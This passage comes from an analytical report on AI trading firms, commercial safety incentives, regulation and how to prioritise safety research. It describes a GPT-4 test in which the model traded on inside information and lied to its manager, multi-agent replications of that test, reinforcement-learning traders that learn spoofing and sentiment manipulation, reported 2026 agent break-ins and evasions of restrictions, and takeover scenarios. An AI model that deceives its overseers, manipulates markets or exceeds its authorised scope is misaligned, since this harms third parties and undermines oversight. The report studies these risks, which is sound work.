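A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of only 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. The workers could also be narrow AI systems. The gain comes from combining different skills that a product needs, so a firm made up only of trading systems would not get it.

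Larger firms can divide the work more finely, but their members spend more time keeping one another informed. If y is the workers' average ability to coordinate, the most productive size for a firm in the model's main example is:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

When y is 0.75, the figure for most of the human workers, the best firm size is six people. At 0.9 it is about 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. As y approaches 1 the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. If demand is large enough, a single giant AI firm then supplies the whole market. Better skills raise output per worker but don't change the best size. Each AI's skills could therefore improve steadily for a long time with little change in how the economy is organised, followed by a sudden change when the AIs learn to coordinate.

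Jobs can disappear suddenly at a lower level of coordination. In one version of the example, twelve specialists keep their jobs as the AIs' coordination improves from 0.80 to about 0.85. At that point, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. When the AIs get more skilled but coordinate no better, they replace people gradually inside mixed firms.

Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind call these outcomes scenarios, not forecasts. They admit that the formula behind the example is somewhat ad hoc, and its sharp threshold follows from how they define coordination. They also cite evidence that AI agents still coordinate badly. In one set of tests, teams of language models failed at 41 to 87% of their tasks because of misunderstandings, information lost between agents and faulty checks. In July 2026, however, about 700 of OpenAI's agents coordinated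 a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a security test without being told to. Imas and colleagues rightly treat this as a breakdown of control, but it also suggests that large groups of agents can sometimes work together very well.

The giant firm in the model also needs customers who will keep buying at a good price. A firm selling software or research might find them. A trading firm with a million perfectly coordinated agents would still move prices against itself when it traded, so coordination alone wouldn't remove the limits on its trading profits.

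### Trading compared with other industries

Software meets most of the conditions. Nearly every industry uses it, and AI is itself software. Crafts's comparison figures show that the share of American business income earned by computers, software and communications equipment rose from 3.3% in 1974–1990 to 6.3% in 1996–2001, while prices fell quickly. Logistics, the storage and movement of goods, also serves almost every industry. As railways got cheaper in Britain, their receipts grew from 1% to 6% of GDP, but cheaper delivery does little to improve AI.

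Drug discovery could benefit patients enormously without changing how most industries work. Its human steps are also among the slowest, since doctors need years to learn whether a drug is safe and effective. None of the five industries has yet met the condition on human work. The ratings in the table are this report's own judgements.

| Industry | Do many industries use it? | Does spending grow as the price falls? | Does it speed up invention elsewhere? | Does it lead to better AI? | What human work holds it back? |
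|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Yes, but with little influence on managers | Probably not | Very little | Only by paying for computers | Building what investors pay for |
| Software | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Deciding what to build and changing how people work |
| AI research | Yes, through the models it produces | Probably | Disputed | Yes, but the process probably can't sustain itself yet | Choosing research directions and supplying data from real work |
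| Drug discovery | Few outside medicine | Partly | Mainly in medicine | No | Clinical trials |
| Logistics | Yes | Probably | Very little | Very little | Loading, driving and building roads |

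## Whether commercial pressure would make a trading firm's AI safe

Trading is a poor candidate for spreading change through the economy, but a trading firm could still build a dangerous system, and the firm would decide how much to spend on making it safe. The proposer in the 2020 dispute thought that a firm could neglect safety and keep making money right up to a catastrophe. The argument has four steps:

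- profit gives the firm a usable training signal;
- the firm can cap its losses by limiting the capital that a system controls;
- harm to outsiders doesn't appear in the firm's accounts;
- so no loss need warn the firm before a catastrophe.

### What a cap on losses leaves out

The claim about the training signal is mostly right, but the signal leaves out costs that arrive late. Byrd points out in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) that breaking a financial regulation may bring a penalty only years afterwards. A system that learns from each day's profit therefore learns nothing from the fine, and may come to favour trades that eventually lose the firm money.

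The cap on losses works only if the system can't borrow money or sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). A short seller's possible loss is unlimited because the share price can keep rising. If the firm rules out both, an AI that controls $200 million can lose at most $200 million on its trades.

Other people's losses are not limited in this way. Suppose the AI trades an asset with a daily volume of $2 billion and a daily volatility of 2%, and other people hold $50 billion of contracts that pay out according to the asset's price at four o'clock. Just before four, the AI spends its whole allowance on the asset. The square-root law, with the constant Y set to 1, gives the percentage rise in the price, and everyone who bet on a lower price loses that percentage of their contracts' value. These figures are this report's own.

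| Capital the AI controls | Most the firm can lose | Rise in the price | Loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | 0.63% | $316 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | 0.32% | $158 million |
| $12.5 million | $12.5 million | 0.16% | $79 million |

Each time the firm tightens the limit, its own greatest possible loss falls by three-quarters, but the loss to outsiders falls only by half. The firm would also lose far less than its limit. With $200 million to spend, it would pay about $0.8 million extra for the asset because its own buying would push up the price. Those on the other side of the contracts gain whatever the losers lose, so the economy as a whole gets poorer only if the losses have further effects, such as forced sales by losers who had borrowed.

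A system might even do this on purpose. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a trader with a stake in a benchmark, which is a price that other contracts refer to. The trader learned some of its strategies through reinforcement learning. It did worse in the market where it traded but gained significantly from the benchmark, at the expense of third parties with the opposite stake.

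A limit on holdings also doesn't restrict what a system does besides trading. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a reinforcement-learning trader a limit of 1,000 shares in either direction. The agent could also choose how positive or negative a social media post should sound, and a language model wrote the post in that tone. The agent learned to raise its profit by adjusting the tone of its posts, because another trader in the simulation bought and sold based only on the tone of the feed. That made the other trader much easier to fool than a real market would be.

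### Why the firm might pay for safety anyway

A firm has a good commercial reason to make its system reliable, because the cap on how much money the AI controls limits the firm's profit. Suppose a $10 billion fund earns 20% a year on the money its AI controls. The AI makes $40 million a year if it is capped at 2% of the fund and $1 billion if it is capped at 50%, as long as price impact doesn't reduce the return. Managers will raise the cap only if they trust the system, so they will pay for testing. But they will mostly test for what could hurt the fund, and a higher cap lets the system move prices further.

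The sceptic in the 2020 dispute replied that a system powerful enough to transform the world could do unlimited damage. A limit on a trading account doesn't protect against a system that can act outside the account. The sceptic is right, but the firm's own loss is still limited, because a company can't lose more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has an AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $10 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $50 million a year. On financial grounds, they would spend no more than that to remove the danger entirely.

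The owners also have lives and families to protect, and this could influence them more than the money, but only if they believed the AI was dangerous.

Perhaps trading firms would learn from smaller failures, fines and lost clients before anything terrible happened. Clients are a weak source of pressure, because a firm that trades its own money has none. But such a firm depends on exchanges, clearing houses and lenders, which can cut it off within a day if its system behaves wildly. Knight Capital needed new investors to survive 45 minutes of faulty trading.

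However, firms can't learn from failures that nobody notices. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a hypothetical case in which companies ask AI systems to find profitable trading strategies, and some of the systems break into bank accounts and steal the money. The companies train them to stop, and recorded incidents become rare. But the training penalised only the thefts that people discovered, so the systems may have learned to steal only when they won't be caught. Recorded incidents would fall whether the systems had stopped stealing or become better at hiding it. A bank would usually notice missing money, so the point applies better to offences such as insider trading, where the firm makes a profit and has to rely on the trader's own account of why it traded.

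### A language model that traded on inside information

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, tested GPT-4 in this situation. The model played Alpha, an investment system at a fictional firm. It could look up market data, send messages and trade, and it had to explain each trade to its manager, Amy. It learned from an email that the firm was struggling, and received a tip about an unannounced merger in another message.

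Apollo showed a version of the test at that year's AI summit in Britain. Hogg (2023) reports in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* that the person passing on the tip warned Alpha that management would not like it to trade on such knowledge. Alpha at first decided that the trade was too risky. It changed its mind after receiving more messages that the company might not survive and that everyone was counting on it. It then told Amy that it had relied on market information and internal discussion, and lied when she asked whether it had known about the merger.

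The researchers ran the full test 300 times, according to *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GPT-4 bought the shares about 75% of the time and hid the real reason in about 78% of those cases. When the researchers responded to these deceptive reports by asking whether it had known about the merger, it denied this about 88% of the time. Multiplying the three figures shows that GPT-4 did all three in roughly half of all runs.

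Changes to the prompt made a large difference:

| Version of the prompt | Share of runs with the illegal trade | Share of those trades with the reason hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 75% | about 78% |
| Told not to trade illegally | about 8% | about 95% |
| No email about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% |
| No pressure at all | none | – |

A plain instruction, which any firm could write, prevented most of the illegal trades. But when the model broke the rule anyway, it almost always hid that it had. A firm that counted only the trades the model confessed to would overestimate how well its instruction had worked.

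Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that Apollo's experiment doesn't show a model forming its own intention to deceive. He imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and keeps quiet, though it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Apollo's prompt supplied the role, the objective and the pressure, and the model may simply have continued the story.

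This is a fair objection to strong claims about what GPT-4 wanted. It matters less for commercial pressure, because a real firm also gives its system a role and an objective, and its managers apply the pressure. A false report would still misinform a manager, and Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behaviour can do harm wherever it comes from.

In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on seven newer models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, whose weights anyone can download. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In another, one agent gathered information, a second proposed a strategy, and a third made the trade and reported to management.

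Single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs, and teams in 68.2%. Once they had traded, both hid the reason about 91% of the time, so teams deceived the manager more often mainly because they made more illegal trades. When the firm's survival was at stake, single agents traded illegally in 41.5% of runs and teams in 95.6%, and ethical instructions no longer helped much. Even with those instructions, teams under this pressure made the illegal trade, hid the reason and kept lying in 80% of runs.

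None of the seven is a leading model of 2026, so we can't infer from the results how one would behave. Another language model did the scoring, which may have introduced errors. But the division of work resembles what trading firms are starting to build, such as Man Group's chain of research agents.

Onyame and colleagues also reduced the problem by training the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading. The teams' rate of illegal trading fell from 68% to 37%, and the share of runs in which they kept up the lie fell from 62% to 30%. A second stage, in which a small model trained for honesty corrected each larger model's own answers, brought that share down to 15%. The models lost little ability, at most about 3 percentage points on any of three standard tests. A firm that knew about the problem could easily accept this loss, but the untreated system makes more profitable trades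 and reports that they were legal.

### Trading systems that learn to manipulate prices

A system can break the rules without using language. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd tested whether an AI trader that learned only from profit would discover spoofing. A spoofer who owns a share places buy orders just below the current price. Other traders take these as a sign of demand and bid the price up, and the spoofer then sells the share and cancels the orders.

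The simulated market contained 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that tried to predict prices from other traders' orders. Byrd first let the learning agent only buy at the current price, sell what it held or do nothing, and it earned about $400 a day. When he also let it place and cancel waiting orders, it learned to spoof, and its average profit rose to between roughly $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its orders. A separate network that Byrd had trained to recognise spoofing gave the agent's behaviour a score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.842 for a program he had written to spoof deliberately.

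Byrd also trained a version that avoided spoofing. He multiplied the agent's reward for a profitable trade by one minus the detector's score, so trades that looked like spoofing earned very little reward. In another version, he used the detector to make suspicious actions less likely. The next table compares the agents at the same order size.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
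| Can't place or cancel waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| Free to do anything | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Detector reduces its reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Detector steers its choice of action | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The free agent occasionally made enormous losses, probably when somebody accepted an order it had meant to cancel. Both guided versions avoided these losses, which supports the reply that an unreliable system is worth less. But the average of $61,764 already includes them, so a firm that cared only about average profit would still choose the spoofer.

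The spoofer's effect on other traders was far larger than its own profit. The ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day, over a hundred times what the spoofer made, based on multiplying Byrd's averages by the number of traders of each type. Nearly all of this money went to the 1,000 ordinary traders, whom Byrd thinks the fast traders had been exploiting. The spoofer's accounts would not show the other traders' gains or losses.

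A fine could change the firm's choice. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who relies less on spoofing as the fine rises. In Byrd's market, spoofing earns about $40,000 a day more than the best guided version, or $10 million over 250 trading days. If regulators had a 10% chance of catching the firm in any year, the fine would, by our estimate, have to exceed $100 million to make spoofing the less profitable choice. The bank JPMorgan Chase paid $920 million in 2020 to settle a spoofing case, but the conduct had gone on for about eight years.

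A cap on the firm's losses might even encourage manipulation. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, find that an algorithm spoofs more often if the market maker using it is more willing to risk a loss on the assets it holds. A firm that is risking only 2% of its money has little reason to worry about such a loss.

The evidence that such systems would succeed in real markets is weaker. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studied a simulated market in which small orders move the price almost as much as large ones. A trader can profit by pushing the price up with small purchases and then selling everything at once. The agent started with no information about how the market worked, but after 500 practice rounds it bought for 20 steps and sold on the 21st. At a moderate level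 of volatility, it made more money than a conventional method that was given the right formula but had to estimate the numbers in it.

No method made a reliable profit at the highest level of volatility, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's real share price. The agent also had less to discover than the result suggests, because its reward for each step favoured buying, as Tsaknaki and colleagues note, and a rule forced it to sell at the end. A firm whose system discovered manipulation by accident would have more data than this agent had, but it would face real volatility and other traders who adapt.

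### What developers did when warned in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI developers learned that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope and harmed outsiders. The developers' responses are the best available test of whether a company stops when warned.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After finding that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our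 alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September another of its agents got round a restriction during training, and the company announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

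None of the reported reasons for these decisions was a fall in revenue. This suggests that a company will sometimes stop for reasons other than losing money, but it also means the pauses aren't evidence that ordinary commercial pressure works. The companies may have feared lawsuits, new laws or damage to their reputations, or their staff may have been alarmed. The second incident at OpenAI came less than a month after the company had resumed its largest run, so the first round of repairs was not enough.

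The warnings also came late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its breaches at the end of July, although the tests went back to April. OpenAI and Anthropic are both large companies with staff who look for this kind of problem.

A secretive trading firm would probably hear even less. A company whose computers have been broken into can investigate and publish what it finds, but an investor who loses money because of a strange price movement usually can't tell who caused it. Public market data don't show which orders came from the same trader. Exchanges and regulators can find out, as the Tokyo data show, but they have to suspect something first. The firm also has no public users to post examples of odd behaviour, and good commercial reasons to stop its staff from talking about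 its systems.

A trading firm would also know precisely what a pause would cost. Jane Street's reported profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 is about $114 million a day. If all of that had depended on one system, switching it off for two weeks would have cost about $1.6 billion. A firm could instead pause training and let the existing system go on trading. That would cost much less, but it would help only if the danger lay in the next version.

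Trading firms routinely cut back or switch off losing strategies, a habit AI laboratories are still learning, and people at many firms can stop an algorithm within seconds. This makes it easy to act on a warning about financial losses. But a warning about harm to people outside the firm would have to reach someone with the authority to give up a profitable system, and there is no example from 2026 of a trading firm giving one up for that reason.

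### Which laws would reach a trading-only model

The law might make a trading firm's AI safe if the firm's own interests don't. Laws about advanced AI mostly identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them, but all three of the main laws also require the model to be general. A model confined to trading might therefore fall outside them, even if the firm trained it on the scale of a leading laboratory.

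The European Union's AI Act puts duties on "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the model is general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude, for example, models that can only play chess or simulate the weather, however much computing their training took. A model that can only forecast prices would also be excluded. The Act also lists high-risk uses, including judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life insurance, but not trading.

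California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A price-forecasting network would fail to meet at least the last two criteria.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined the models it covered by the amount and cost of computing. It did not require a model to be general-purpose, so it could have applied to a trading model that cost more than $100 million to train. Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

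The wording matters most for the world-modelling trader, which has broad abilities although its only reward is profit. The European definition depends on what a model can do, so it might cover this system. California's depends on what the developer designed the model for, and a firm could truthfully say it designed the model to make money from trading. But under the European Act's recitals, a developer's own model doesn't count as placed on the market if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a service for others and don't affect people's rights. A firm that trades its own money could try to rely on this.

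The case is simpler when a customer allows a language model only to trade. The model's original developer has the same duties for that copy as for every other copy, because none of the three definitions depends on what a customer allows the model to do.

Even where SB 53 applies, it isn't aimed at the harm a trading system is most likely to do. The catastrophic risks it lists include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed without human supervision, and models that escape their developers' control. Property damage counts only above $1 billion, and a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

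The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, applies to any trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. It applies regardless of how general the system is or how much computing went into it. Firms must test their algorithms, set limits on orders, watch trading as it happens and be able to cancel all their orders at once. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to block orders that are clearly mistaken or exceed preset credit limits. The commission brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital.

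These rules are aimed at faulty programs, disorderly markets and dishonest traders. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, published a briefing on how to supervise algorithmic trading. Such a briefing can explain firms' existing duties but can't create new ones. A supervisor who follows the rules will ask whether a system could flood an exchange with orders, but doesn't have to ask whether it could write software, deceive its managers or do harm if stolen.

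Byrd concludes that a firm whose system learned to spoof by accident might not have broken the American rule against spoofing. The law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intention of cancelling it, and the futures regulator's guidance says that merely reckless trading doesn't count. European law is stricter. It generally treats orders that send misleading signals as manipulation, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

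## How the likelihood of each pathway should steer safety research

Commercial pressure and the law may not make a trading firm's AI safe, so outside researchers might have to help. But a researcher who studies trading systems has less time for other dangers, and the trading pathway may be too unlikely to justify the effort.

A simple rule helps with this choice. The value of one more unit of work on a pathway, such as a year of one researcher's time, is:

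value = p · h · t

Here p is the probability that AI takes the pathway, h is the expected harm if it does and nobody intervenes, and t is the fraction of that harm the work removes. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide to choosing research topics, describes a similar approach based on how important a problem is, how easy it is to make progress on it, and how little attention it has had. Importance is p times h. The other two affect t. Neglect raises it because the first people to work on a problem can usually start with the easiest improvements.

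Suppose general AI has a probability of 0.6, the trading pathway has a probability of 0.02, and both would do the same harm. All figures in this example are invented. General AI is then 30 times as likely, so the next year of work should go to trading only if it would remove a share of the harm more than 30 times larger there. If a year of work removes 0.1% of the harm from general AI, a year on trading would have to remove more than 3% of the harm from trading.

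A thirtyfold difference is possible if hardly anyone works on trading. Suppose t is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on a pathway, and 600 people work on general AI. The next person would then do more good working on trading as long as fewer than 20 people already do. So even a low probability justifies a small group of specialists. But if a trading disaster would do only a tenth as much harm, t has to be 300 times larger for trading than for general AI, and the group shrinks to two.

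Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the organisation Rethink Priorities, supposes an 80% chance that AI aligned with human values will be good for animals. He still thinks the other 20% could make work on animals very cost-effective, because such work gets much less than a fifth of the funding that AI safety does. But neglect doesn't always make more work worthwhile. Few outsiders study trading firms' AI, partly because the firms keep it secret, and that secrecy also makes progress harder.

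If work helps on several pathways, its value is the sum of p · h · t over those pathways, which can change the ranking. The next table adds a third pathway, in which AI systems in many industries transform the economy together, and sets h at 1,000 units for all three pathways.

| Project | t for general AI (p = 0.6) | t for many industries (p = 0.2) | t for trading (p = 0.02) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
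| Safeguards for general AI | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Market safeguards | 0 | 0 | 4% | 0.80 |
| Detecting deception | 0.08% | 0.08% | 2% | 1.04 |

The deception project has the highest total, although it does less for general AI than the safeguards for general AI and less for trading than market safeguards. It also depends less on the guess about trading. It would still come first if the trading pathway were impossible, and market safeguards would overtake it only if trading's p were above about 3.2%. Without the deception project, market safeguards would come first, because their t is 40 times that of the safeguards for general AI.

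### Why the order of AI's effects matters

The rule treats each pathway as if the others didn't affect it. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI's early effects will change who has power, what tools people have and how they think about AI, and therefore which preparations for later effects are worth making. The essay compares three trajectories. The recommendations for rapid growth come from *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter version of the essay.

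| Trajectory | What happens | What to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough makes it improve extremely fast | Prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up growth and research in many industries, and an intelligence explosion comes later | Learn to use huge amounts of AI labour well, and plan for governments that can't keep up with private groups |
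| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and cooperate | Prepare for ambitious cooperation, and guard against AI that misleads its users |

The same plan can be good on one trajectory and poor on another. If an intelligence explosion comes suddenly, the institutions that deal with it will be much like today's, and most other problems can wait until superintelligent AI can help. In a turbocharged economy, different groups may be in power by the time anyone builds general AI, and AI may be a much bigger political issue, so plans that need serious political will are more realistic. If better collective reasoning comes first, Forethought would put less effort into plans that depend on today's ways of making decisions.

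People could also try to change the order. Forethought considers the silent explosion unusually dangerous and suggests speeding up other uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence, such as tools that help people coordinate. Another option is to try to make an early change go better. Only people alive before that change can work on it in time, while later problems will attract more people and perhaps enormous amounts of AI labour. Early changes are also easier to predict.

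The opposing view is that general AI matters most, so safety researchers should concentrate on it. Forethought identifies two arguments for this. First, progress may be too fast for less advanced AI to change much before general AI arrives. Second, if an intelligence explosion comes without warning, few people will have prepared for it, so each person who did will have made a larger difference.

Forethought answers the argument about speed by pointing out that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that today's AI already seems close to what some important changes would need. About a billion people were using chatbots every week by the end of 2025. New tools can also spread through products people already have, as spam filters did through email. On leverage, Forethought thinks the other trajectories also offer good opportunities, and that the proposals for a silent explosion often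 seem underwhelming, though it admits this last judgement is subjective.

The answer about speed has held up fairly well. A sudden explosion is easier to imagine now that AI does more of the work of AI research, but it would no longer go unnoticed. Local opposition to data centres and pauses at leading laboratories have already made AI a public issue. The answer about leverage is weaker, because underwhelming proposals may be a reason to look for better ones.

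None of the three trajectories begins in a single industry. Still, a market failure caused by AI could easily come before general AI, and its later effects might matter more than the money lost. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller connected disruptions gradually cross critical thresholds. A market crash could be one such disruption. Suppose a crash does 1 unit of harm directly, and a world war does 1,000. If the crash makes such a war 5 percentage points more likely, it adds 50 units of expected harm. Almost all the benefit of preventing the crash would then come from making war less likely. The 5-point figure is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real one.

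### Dangerous systems that need not be general

A system might also cause a catastrophe directly without being general. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should include AI well short of human level. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, offer a more exact concept, "prepotent" AI, which is transformative AI that people can't stop. Deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in it agreed to try.

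Critch and Krueger's definition doesn't mention intelligence. They compare a prepotent system to a virus that kills a large animal by copying itself. The virus isn't cleverer than the animal in any general sense, and only has to get past its immune system. They name three abilities that might be enough:

- doing science and engineering better than the world's human experts together;
- copying itself and using up resources too quickly for people to intervene;
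- persuading whole nations to give up control.

A system that only trades has none of these abilities. It might do enormous damage in an afternoon, but governments could close the exchanges, and the system would then have no other way to act. A trading system that also writes news or bargains with companies would come closer to having those abilities, because it could influence people directly.

Critch and Krueger also consider how developers could release a prepotent system by mistake, which the sceptic in the 2020 dispute thought improbable for a trading firm. A system might become prepotent only after its release, when its developers aren't paying attention. Or selection might favour systems that hide their abilities, just as punishing only discovered thefts might favour systems that hide theirs. Both mistakes seem more likely at a firm that measures little besides profit. But neither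 can happen unless a system develops the dangerous ability, and trading firms' forecasting models show no sign of it.

Several organizations can also create the danger together. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, one group runs a powerful system that lacks a key ability and another publishes an algorithm that supplies it, so neither is solely responsible for the result. A trading firm with a huge computing cluster could similarly add an open model from an AI laboratory.

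They argue that a prepotent system would probably be fatal by default. People, unlike machines, need clean water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, and an arbitrary large change to the planet would probably disrupt those conditions. But developers don't choose their systems arbitrarily, and a system trained to serve people might preserve the conditions they need. The argument applies better to systems that become more powerful than their developers expected, because nobody would have designed safeguards for that much power.

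Andrew Critch takes the idea further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), telling several stories about what he calls the "production web". In the main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software gets so good that it replaces many managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities then trade mostly with one another, because they make deals faster than people can.

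Robots and software replace the remaining workers, who get generous payoffs. The firms sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against them. They also stop using ordinary banks, so regulators can't follow their transactions. By the time it becomes clear that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms eventually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

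In another version of the story, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and the others have to follow or lose importance. The outcome is the same, because competition to produce more drives the process whichever company or country takes each step.

Slow human work in other industries limits what a trading firm can do. The production web avoids this limit because automation spreads through every industry its firms need. Trading could supply money and prices, but would be only one part of the web.

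In the fastest story, software organisations that bargain for themselves learn to predict the stock market. One of them gets rich, buys control of large property companies and builds 10,000 free houses a day. If each house cost $100,000, as this report assumes, the bill would be $365 billion a year. That is more than ten times the earlier estimate of what a very good trader could earn from US shares, so the organisation would also need the subsidies from other organisations and the cheap robot labour that the story includes.

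The slower stories also have a problem. A firm whose AI did exactly what its shareholders wanted could automate just as fully, trade in the same network and keep up with its rivals. It is hard to see when it would start using its wealth against those shareholders. The catastrophe therefore seems to need either AI systems with the wrong aims or damage to outsiders, such as pollution, that no government prevents. Competition can certainly make such damage worse.

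Critch recommends two kinds of intervention. The first ensures that each AI system has a strong preference against pushing people aside. The second reduces competitive pressure to a tolerable level and sets up more cooperative ways of doing business. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary. For trading, this would mean working on market rules as well as on each firm's system.

### What researchers have thought likely

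To apply the rule, people need estimates of p. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked AI safety and governance researchers for some in August 2020. They wrote to 135 people and received 75 responses. The respondents were to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had caused it:

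- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about;
- developments in AI make a war between people far worse;
- somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Under the rule, differences in p as small as those among the five hardly matter. If the harm is equal, a project on the least likely of the five needs a t only 1.25 times as large as one on the most likely to deserve the next unit of work.

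However, respondents disagreed much more than the medians suggest. For the single hostile system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was also low, at 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

A trading firm could appear in several of these scenarios, since profit is an easy-to-measure goal and a firm's system might also seek influence. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how likely the trading pathway is. It also defined catastrophe very broadly. A reader pointed out that the definition technically included a nuclear war that someone could have prevented by building AI. Clarke and colleagues had intended to include such cases but agreed that respondents may not have understood this, and one of the researchers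 advised taking the results "with a grain of salt".

Another reader used the medians to estimate that improving cooperation would be about half as valuable as solving the hard problems of alignment. A member of the survey team replied that the scenarios overlap, so one kind of work can help with several of them. Better cooperation, for example, might prevent both a war and a careless release of misaligned AI. The team member recommended comparing specific plans instead of whole fields. The reader countered that uncertainty is also a reason to spread effort widely. The table of projects supports this, since the deception project stays ahead over a wide range of guesses about trading.

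No later survey seems to have asked the same question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measured how convincing AI experts found different accounts of the danger, not how likely they thought each one was. The closest later survey that gives probabilities is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see how others reasoned and can revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the survey involved 272 experts and ran in three rounds in late 2025.

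The experts rated 24 risks for the years 2025 to 2030, first on current trends and then with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective precautions. The two sets of ratings give rough information about t as well as p. The probabilities on current trends come from NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the five risks that stayed above 10% with the precautions and reports that every risk stayed above 5%. The last column is this report's own calculation from these limits.

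| Risk | Chance of catastrophe on current trends | Chance with precautions | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Above 10% | Up to 11.5 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | Above 10% | Up to 11 |
| Power centralisation | 18% | Above 10% | Up to 8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 5 to 10% | 6.6 to 11.6 |
| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% | 2.8 to 7.8 |

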